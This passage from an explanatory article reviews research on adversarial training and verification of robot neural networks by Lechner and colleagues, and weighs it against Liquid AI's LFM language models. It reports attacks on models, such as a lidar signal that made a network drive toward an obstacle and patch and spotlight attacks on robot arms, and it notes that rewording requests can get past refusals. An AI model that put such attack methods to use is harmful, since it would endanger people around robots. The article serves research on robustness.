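| 1 | Three neighbouring beams at most 20 cm, the rest at most 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
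| 2 | One beam at most 20 cm, the rest at most 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | One beam at most 20 cm, the rest at most 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The level 1 network failed to steer the robot around boxes and through a narrow hallway. At level 2, the robot also failed to pass through a gate. These failures all happened while the robot was driving forward, close to the situations that the safety regions cover, and the group classes them as conditional errors. The standard network passed every driving test, but it was the only one open to attack. The group found a lidar signal that made it output "forward" with a large object 10 cm ahead.

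The robot's drop from four passes at level 2 to none at level 3 is odd, because an object at 20 cm is just as dangerous whether the rest of the room is 3 or 4 metres deep. Accuracy on the training data fell from 97.1% to 57.3%, so the network could no longer fit even the examples it was trained on. Interval bounds loosen as regions widen, which probably explains much of the decline. If so, the training method contributed more to the decline than the safety requirement did.

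The group trained the gesture network adversarially with radii of 0, 1 and 2 steps of pixel brightness. They then counted the misread gestures that wrongly switched the robot on or off in seven other scenarios, including a surgical mask, direct sunlight and artificial light. They counted 2 such errors at radius 0, 2 at radius 1 and 18 at radius 2. The errors at radius 2, which the group calls transient, occurred in all seven scenarios. Radius 1 did not increase these errors, but accuracy on unaltered validation pictures fell from 98.4% to 92.8%.

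The radius 2 network gained almost no robustness in return. It classified only 32.5% of the attacked training pictures correctly, no better than guessing among three classes. One likely reason is that the group retrained only the last few layers of ResNet50, a standard image classifier. When the follow-up study retrained all layers on the same dataset, clean validation accuracy at radius 2 rose from 71.9% to 98.7%.

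These results all come from one robot, and each lidar network got a single pass or fail in each scenario. Chance could easily explain a difference of seven passes to five, but probably not seven to none, or 18 misread gestures to 2.

### The follow-up: do better methods help?

By 2022, other researchers had proposed several ways to reduce the performance loss from adversarial training. Lechner and colleagues trained 435 networks to test four of these methods on three robot tasks. The four were larger networks, smoother activation functions in place of ReLU, a stronger penalty on large weights (weight decay), and vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. A journal version of the study followed in 2023.

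In the driving task, a network steered a simulated car from camera images. Lechner and colleagues ran 400 simulations for each network and attack budget, 100 in each of four conditions. The training data came from summer and winter, so autumn and night were new to the networks. A crash means the car left the road. The table gives the number of crashes reported in 2022 for training budgets ε = 0 / 1 / 4 / 8.

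| Network | Summer and winter (200 runs) | Autumn (100 runs) | Night (100 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 / 0 / 14 / 63 | 1 / 30 / 61 / 85 | 36 / 78 / 93 / 87 |
| Larger network | 0 / 0 / 2 / 39 | 1 / 14 / 67 / 86 | 52 / 90 / 87 / 94 |
| Vision transformer | 0 / 2 / 4 / 9 | 0 / 43 / 74 / 78 | 68 / 69 / 81 / 64 |
| Smooth activation | 3 / 5 / 67 / 159 | 1 / 45 / 87 / 91 | 71 / 79 / 90 / 94 |
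| Stronger weight decay | 0 / 0 / 16 / 86 | 7 / 32 / 59 / 87 | 62 / 60 / 91 / 95 |

The larger network and the vision transformer avoided most of the harm from adversarial training in familiar conditions, but not in autumn. There, even the smallest perturbation budget, ε = 1, raised the baseline's crashes from 1 to 30 and the vision transformer's from 0 to 43. Smooth activations, which had helped on standard image datasets, made the driving worse. These runs included no attacks on the car, so they measure only the harm from adversarial training, not any protection it gives.

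The group used the gesture task to measure both clean accuracy and robustness to attack. To test clean accuracy, it photographed a new set of gestures at another time and place. ResNet50 scored 93.5% on these pictures after standard training and 86.1% after adversarial training at ε = 1. On the original validation pictures under attack at ε = 2, its accuracy rose from 49.5% to 93.6%. The largest vision transformer, with 304 million parameters, improved on both measures after the same training. Its accuracy rose from 85.9% to 89.9% on the new pictures and from 74.7% to 95.0% under attack at ε = 2. The 2022 version therefore describes large pretrained and attention-based networks as promising.

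The paper concludes that the remedies bring small improvements, but that the harm from adversarial training is an order of magnitude larger. The ratio varies widely in the 2022 figures. Level 1 safety training lowered the lidar network's accuracy by 8.1 points, and a version with about 16 times as many parameters recovered 3.6 of those points. At level 3, the loss was 31.4 points and the gain was 2.1. No safety-trained network reached 80%, the accuracy the group considered necessary for the real robot.

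The abstract of the 2023 version instead weighs the lost accuracy against the improved robustness itself. The gesture results do not support that wording, because ResNet50 lost 7.4 points on the new pictures and gained 44.1 under attack.

### How likely is an attack?

A network can perform better on average and be less safe in the worst case, or the reverse. Lechner and colleagues themselves argue for robustness, because people have little reason to trust a robot that can be fooled by a change to an image that would not affect a human driver.

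Which network is better depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attacker tampers with a share p of the inputs. The robust network makes fewer errors overall if

p × (accuracy gained under attack) > (1 − p) × (accuracy lost otherwise).

ResNet50 gained 44.1 points on attacked inputs and lost 7.4 on the rest, so the robust network is better once more than about 14% of inputs are attacked. On the original validation pictures it lost only 0.5 points, which lowers the threshold to about 1%. These calculations count all errors as equally bad, but an attacker would choose the most damaging ones, so the real threshold may be lower. Still, attacks on even 1% of inputs would be a lot for most robots today.

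Lechner told TechTalks in written comments that methods for making networks robust "do not come for free". He called adversarial robustness a secondary objective and said that high standard accuracy should come first in most applications. He added that the standard network had never crashed the robot in the group's tests, "which again questions the whole point" of adversarial training. But nobody attacked the robot in those tests, so they can't show how much adversarial training would help during an attack.

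### Recent tests on larger models

The 2021 finding no longer holds as a general statement about robots. Much of the newer evidence is about vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, usually of a robot arm.

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained such models against the worst small errors in their own actions and against disturbed inputs. Its algorithm kept selecting the most harmful type of disturbance. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested training against adversarial patches, which are patterns placed in a camera's view. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) studied attacks with a coloured spotlight. The table gives success rates before and after robust training.

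| Study and setting | Normal conditions | Attacked or disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, simulation, 17 disturbances | 96.0% → 95.5% | 62.6% → 76.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulation, goal tasks, patches on two cameras | 97.2% → 96.4% | 22.2% → 96.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulation, long tasks, patches on two cameras | 93.2% → 92.6% | 10.0% → 85.2% |
| Watanabe and colleagues, real arm, all colours varied | 78.8% → 48.8% | 21.3% → 37.5% |
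| Watanabe and colleagues, real arm, hue kept fixed | 78.8% → 95.0% | 21.3% → 88.8% |

In the three models Zhang and colleagues tested, training against patches lowered success under normal conditions by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. On a real robot arm facing printed patches, it raised average success from 20.3% to 48.5%. Zhang and colleagues do not report how the retrained models performed on that arm without patches, so the effect on normal success there is unknown.

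*Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside test of RobustVLA, using it as a baseline for a new method. RobustVLA hardly changed success rates in normal simulation. On two real arms, whose joints never moved exactly as commanded, it raised average success by 7 to 11 points. But under simulated wear and heavy loads, one model gained only 0.7 points on average, and the other lost 2.9.

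The drop to 48.8% in the colour experiment is what the 2021 paper would call a conditional error. The robot had to pick a red or a blue ball as instructed. Training with randomly shifted colours had taught the network to ignore colour, and in 90% of its failures it grasped the wrong ball. A common simulated benchmark did not reveal this because its tasks seldom depend on colour. Success there was 89.4% before the same kind of training and 89.8% after, and it stayed at 90.5% with grey pictures. Watanabe and colleagues sampled the changes at random instead of searching for the worst ones, so this was adversarial training only in a loose sense. Keeping the hue fixed solved the problem for one model, but a second improved only from 47.5% to 51.3%.

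Training a model to resist one attack may not protect it against another. When Zhang and colleagues optimised new patches against the retrained model, its success on the long tasks dropped from 85.2% to 43.8%. Training an older model against patches raised its success under that attack from zero to 60.4% on one set of tasks, but to only 2.8% under an attack that diverts the model's attention. None of these VLA studies provides a guarantee like the one for the lidar network, so they do not show whether certified training still reduces performance as much as it did in 2021.

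Outside VLAs, the loss in normal performance depends heavily on the method. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), two networks that recognise a location from a picture lost 9.5 and 6.9 points of clean accuracy after three rounds of plain adversarial training, but 2.2 and 1.4 points with the anchored variant. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), increasing the attacks on a fixed schedule weakened normal performance, while adjusting them to the controller's progress largely avoided this. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a method that beat its baselines both in normal operation and under attacks on the controller's actions.

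Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, is more pessimistic, estimating that VLAs typically lose 5–15% of their clean accuracy to regain 10–50% of the lost robustness. Tai also proves an upper limit on the sum of capability and robustness, both measured as information. For one widely used model, the limit is about 5,000 units, and capability uses about 7.5 of them. A tighter version, specific to the model's image encoder, lowers the limit to between 86 and 142 units. Capability still uses only 5–9% of that, so the theorem does not rule out improving both in current models.

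## What Liquid AI promises and what the research supports

Liquid AI is named after another line of Lechner's research, small brain-inspired networks that steer robots and cars. He developed them with Ramin Hasani, now the company's chief executive, in the same years that he worked on the proofs and the robot experiments.

### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

A liquid neuron has a state that changes continuously, and its input affects how fast. The usual measure of that speed is the time constant, roughly how long the state takes to cover 63% of the distance to a new value. In a liquid time-constant network, the time constant equals τ/(1 + τf), where τ is a fixed number and f is a learned function of the network's inputs and states. With τ = 1 second, the time constant is one second when f = 0 and a quarter of a second when f = 3. The network's weights are the same in both cases.

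In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) used such neurons to keep a car in its lane. The sparse wiring loosely follows the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. The work came out of Hasani's dissertation. He and Lechner designed and carried out the research, and Henzinger and two other co-authors supervised it and helped with the design. One part of the system condenses each camera image into 32 features, and a control network of 19 neurons with 253 connections turns those features into a steering command. The whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters, according to MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*.

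"Auditable" meant that people could follow the control network neuron by neuron. The team examined each neuron's activity and time constant during the drive, and Hasani said they could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. They also found that the system relied mainly on the curbside and the horizon in the picture. This inspection by experts proved nothing about roads the car had not driven. It was most complete for the 19 control neurons, but their 253 connections account for only a small share of the system's 75,000 parameters, so the image-processing part must hold most of them.

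The researchers compared the networks' steering with that of human drivers in recordings, and an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, matched it most closely. They then let the networks drive a real car on a private track and added random noise to the camera images. With the noise, the LSTM no longer drove properly, but the small network still drove well. All the networks in the track test were trained on a human's driving on that track, because none of those trained on public roads generalised well to it. Synced (2020) reported that the full system was 63 times smaller than the best convolutional network. Because the noise was random, the test did not measure resistance to an attacker who searches for the most harmful change.

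### Bounding a liquid network's behaviour

Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *GoTube*, applied verification to networks of this kind. They asked which states a continuous-time system can reach if it starts anywhere in a small ball of states. Their method computes a tube, which consists of one larger ball for each time step:

1. It draws random points from the surface of the starting ball. The surface is enough because the states farthest from the centre's path always come from there.
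2. It simulates the centre and all the points, and measures how far each point ends up from the centre.
3. It multiplies the largest distance by a tightness factor, often 1.1. If the largest distance is 2.0, the ball for that time step has a radius of 2.2.
4. It draws a cap around each point, a patch of the starting surface from which, with the chosen confidence, no state ends up outside that radius.
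5. It adds points until the caps cover enough of the surface to reach the desired confidence.

The radius r of a cap solves λr + Δr² = s, where s is the gap between the point's final distance and the ball's radius, λ is how strongly the system stretches distances near the point, and Δ is a statistical estimate of how quickly that stretching varies. For example, a point that ends up 1.2 from the centre has a gap of 1.0. With λ = 1.5 and Δ = 1, its cap has a radius of 0.5.

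Older tools carry an enclosure from one step to the next, and it widens as errors accumulate. GoTube avoids this by following individual points. Gruenbacher and colleagues ran it on five neural models. Two balanced a pole on a cart, one with a liquid network and the other with an ordinary continuous-time network. The best older tool bounded the liquid version for 0.35 seconds and the ordinary one for 1 second, but failed on both at 10 seconds. GoTube bounded both for 10 seconds at 95% confidence. The other three models stabilised a linear system, balanced a pendulum and produced oscillations. The oscillating network had 16 state variables, twice as many as earlier benchmarks of this type.

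The guarantee is statistical, which makes it weaker than a proof, and the theorem covers one time step at a time. If each of 10 steps has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. The "arbitrary" time horizon in the paper means any finite length, whereas an invariant set covers unlimited time. Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables and that the method does not yet handle random dynamics.

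### How the pitch changed

Liquid AI announced itself in December 2023 with $37.6 million in seed funding. Liquid AI (2023) promised foundation models (large general-purpose networks) built on a framework that "leads to causality, interpretability, and efficiency". Stephen Pagliuca, whose family office co-led the funding round, contrasted the technology's explainability with the "black box" of existing models. Hasani told TechCrunch, in remarks that MIT News reprinted, that the accountability and safety of large models were "of paramount importance". On his page *Entrepreneurship*, co-founder Alexander Amini describes the company's mission as building systems that are "capable, efficient, highly aligned, and trustworthy".

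Liquid AI's first models came out in the autumn of 2024. ETCentric's *MIT Spinoff Liquid Eschews GPTs for Its Fluid Approach to AI* (2024) described their building blocks as based on the theory of dynamical systems, signal processing and numerical linear algebra.

Liquid AI now calls itself an "efficiency-first" company. It argues that data centres alone cannot meet the demand for AI, and that nearly 2.2 billion devices able to run a foundation model ship every year, counting only phones, PCs, wearables and cars. It also wants its systems to learn from each user and "improve safely after they ship". Its mission statement still includes the words "highly aligned, and trustworthy". In 2023 the company described its products as interpretable, but interpretability now appears mainly in its values for employees, who are expected to prefer mechanisms they can inspect to "black-box shortcuts".

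### What the current models are made of

The company's Liquid Foundation Models (LFMs) are language models, some of which also handle images or sound. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models with 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters. Most layers are gated short convolutions, which mix information from three neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token's data passes through one gate before the mixing and another after, and the input sets both.

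For example, suppose three neighbouring tokens have the values 2, 5 and 4, and the first gate is 1, 0 and 1. Multiplying each value by its gate leaves 2, 0 and 4. With mixing weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted sum is 1.8, and a second gate of 0.5 reduces it to 0.9. A minority of layers use attention, the main mechanism in Transformers, which lets a token use information from any earlier part of the text.

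Liquid AI chose this design with an automated search that tested candidates on a phone and a laptop. The candidates included two kinds of block descended from the founders' liquid networks, but the chosen design uses neither. State-space blocks are related to liquid networks, but adding them or similar components to the chosen design did not improve overall quality and usually made the models slower or increased their memory use. The company says liquid networks helped inspire how LFM2 adapts its processing to the input. The models do not contain the continuous-time neurons of the steering network and GoTube.

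The newest generation uses more attention. The 1.7-billion-parameter text model in Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) has 24 layers. Thirteen are convolutions and 11 use attention, five of them only over a short window. According to Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026), the largest current model has 24 billion parameters but uses only 2 billion for each token. The smallest in the same family has 230 million parameters.

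### Interpretability and resistance to attack

The steering network offers little support for calling these models interpretable. LFM3's text model has about 23,000 times as many parameters as the entire steering system and is built from different components. Hasani told MIT CSAIL that "achieving this degree of interpretability is impossible for larger deep learning models". Users can read the reasoning that the 24-billion-parameter model writes out before it answers, but that text doesn't show them which neurons produced it.

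There is also little evidence on attacks. The *LFM2 Technical Report* gives LFM2-Audio, a speech model, a score of 98.85 out of 100 on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. A larger competitor scored 88.46. That is a good result, but a fixed list of requests cannot show how the model would fare against someone who keeps rewording a request until it works. The main results for the text models cover knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and languages, but not refusals or attacks.

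The company has also worked on a more ordinary kind of reliability. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses reasoning models that repeat the same passage until they run out of space, which small models are especially prone to do. The method reduces the rate of such loops by up to 90%. If a model got stuck on 10% of difficult problems, a 90% reduction would leave 1%. This is a useful improvement in a measured failure rate, but not a guarantee that a model will not loop.

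### What a proof would have to cover

The gap in size between the networks in Lechner's research and the company's models is large.

| Network | Size | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steering system, 2020 | 75,000 parameters | Inspection of neurons, driving tests with noise |
| Oscillating network in GoTube, 2022 | 16 state variables | Statistical bounds over 2 seconds |
| Controller for a randomly disturbed pendulum, 2021 | About 17,000 parameters | Proof that it reaches its target |
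| Classifier of handwritten digits, 2023 | Over 3 million parameters | Robustness proofs for 95.6% of test images |
| Smallest LFM2.5 model, 2026 | 230 million parameters | Benchmarks |
| LFM3 text model, 2026 | 1.7 billion parameters | Benchmarks |
| Largest LFM2.5 model, 2026 | 24 billion parameters | Benchmarks |

The smallest LFM2.5 model is about 75 times as large as the digit classifier, and the largest is about 8,000 times as large. Faster verifiers would make larger models easier to verify, but a proof also needs a specification. The classifier's specification was robustness to small pixel changes. Nobody has a formula for "the answer is honest" or "the advice does no harm". A narrower property, such as always producing output in a valid format, would be easier to specify, but there would still be too many possible inputs to test them all. LFM2 has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so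 the number of possible ten-token prompts is 65,536^10, which has 49 digits.

Lechner's own papers imply that two features of the products would cause further trouble, though Liquid AI's documents do not discuss either feature in terms of proofs.

The first is rounding. LFM3's text model fits into about 1 GB because each weight can take up only 4 bits. A proof about the full-precision network is therefore about a different function from the one that runs on the phone. Suppose that, in exact arithmetic, the right answer always leads by at least 0.3 points. The proof still holds for the rounded network if rounding can change the lead by at most 0.2, but the question is open if rounding can change it by 0.4. In their 2020 paper on rounding, Lechner and his co-authors found many images for which the verdict did change. LFM2 also runs on several software systems that use different number formats,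 so a proof would have to cover each of them or bound the differences between them.

The second is learning after release. A proof for one set of weights doesn't automatically cover the next set. A liquid neuron is "adaptive" in that it changes its speed while its weights stay fixed, which is why GoTube could analyse it, but a model that learns from its user may change its weights. The safe ranges of weights that Lechner and his colleagues computed for Bayesian controllers are a partial answer, but they did this only for very small networks. A company could instead keep the weights fixed and store new knowledge elsewhere, but then the proof would have to cover the model together with its changing memory.

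Ordinary safety tests have the same weakness. Liquid AI releases LFM3's weights and advertises that customers can retrain every model in the family on a single graphics processor. TrustList's *LFM3-1.7B* (2026) gives the licence as the LFM Open License v1.0, which has its own terms for commercial use. Open weights help safety research by letting outsiders examine and attack the model. But their results apply to the version they tested, and a customer's retrained copy may behave differently.

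### What "alignment" means in training

The *LFM2 Technical Report* describes a training stage called preference alignment. It starts with about a million conversations. For each one, the partly trained model generates five answers, and other language models score them along with any answers already in the data. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. After filtering, about 700,000 conversations remain.

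Training then makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. In one version, it maximises

log σ(r₁/n₁ − r₂/n₂), where r = β · log(new probability / old probability).

r₁ belongs to the better answer and r₂ to the worse, n₁ and n₂ are the answers' lengths in tokens, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing by length keeps long answers from counting more just because they are long.

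This is a standard way to make a model more helpful, and the models follow instructions well for their size. The 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 79.56% on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. But the training optimizes for what a jury of language models prefers on average, which does not show that a model does what people want in unfamiliar or hostile situations.

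Liquid AI filtered the preference data for undesirable behaviour, but it also removed unhelpful answers and examples containing refusals from the data for the preceding training stage. Removing the refusals probably makes the model less likely to refuse needlessly, though it may also remove examples of a model rightly declining a harmful request. The report's discussion of limitations covers hardware, capability, languages, images and sound, but not safety.

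### How much of the research carries over

The founders' research probably shaped the company. They had long worked with small networks on limited hardware, and Lechner had studied how rounding affects a network. In keeping with that work, Liquid AI's architecture search measures each candidate in the low-precision form that will run on the device, because the company found that simpler stand-ins, such as the size of a model's memory cache, did not reliably predict speed or memory use. Lechner's verification papers similarly argue that safety checks should examine the network that actually runs.

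This influence is easiest to see in the models' efficiency. For safety, Liquid AI relies on different methods, mainly preference training, data filtering and benchmarks. Lechner's company biography, *Mathias Lechner*, mentions the ISTA award for his safety proofs. The award is evidence of his expertise, but not of the safety of models to which nobody has applied those proofs.

Lechner still does some work on verification, and has a tool paper at the 2025 edition of Computer Aided Verification, a leading conference in the field. But his recent work with Liquid AI is on other topics. *Liquid Labs*, a list of the company's research, includes papers he co-authored on expanding a model's vocabulary and on letting a model predict whether it will succeed at a task. The second is relevant to trust, because a model that predicts it will probably fail can stop or hand the task to a better tool. None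 of the papers on the list is about formally verifying a neural network.
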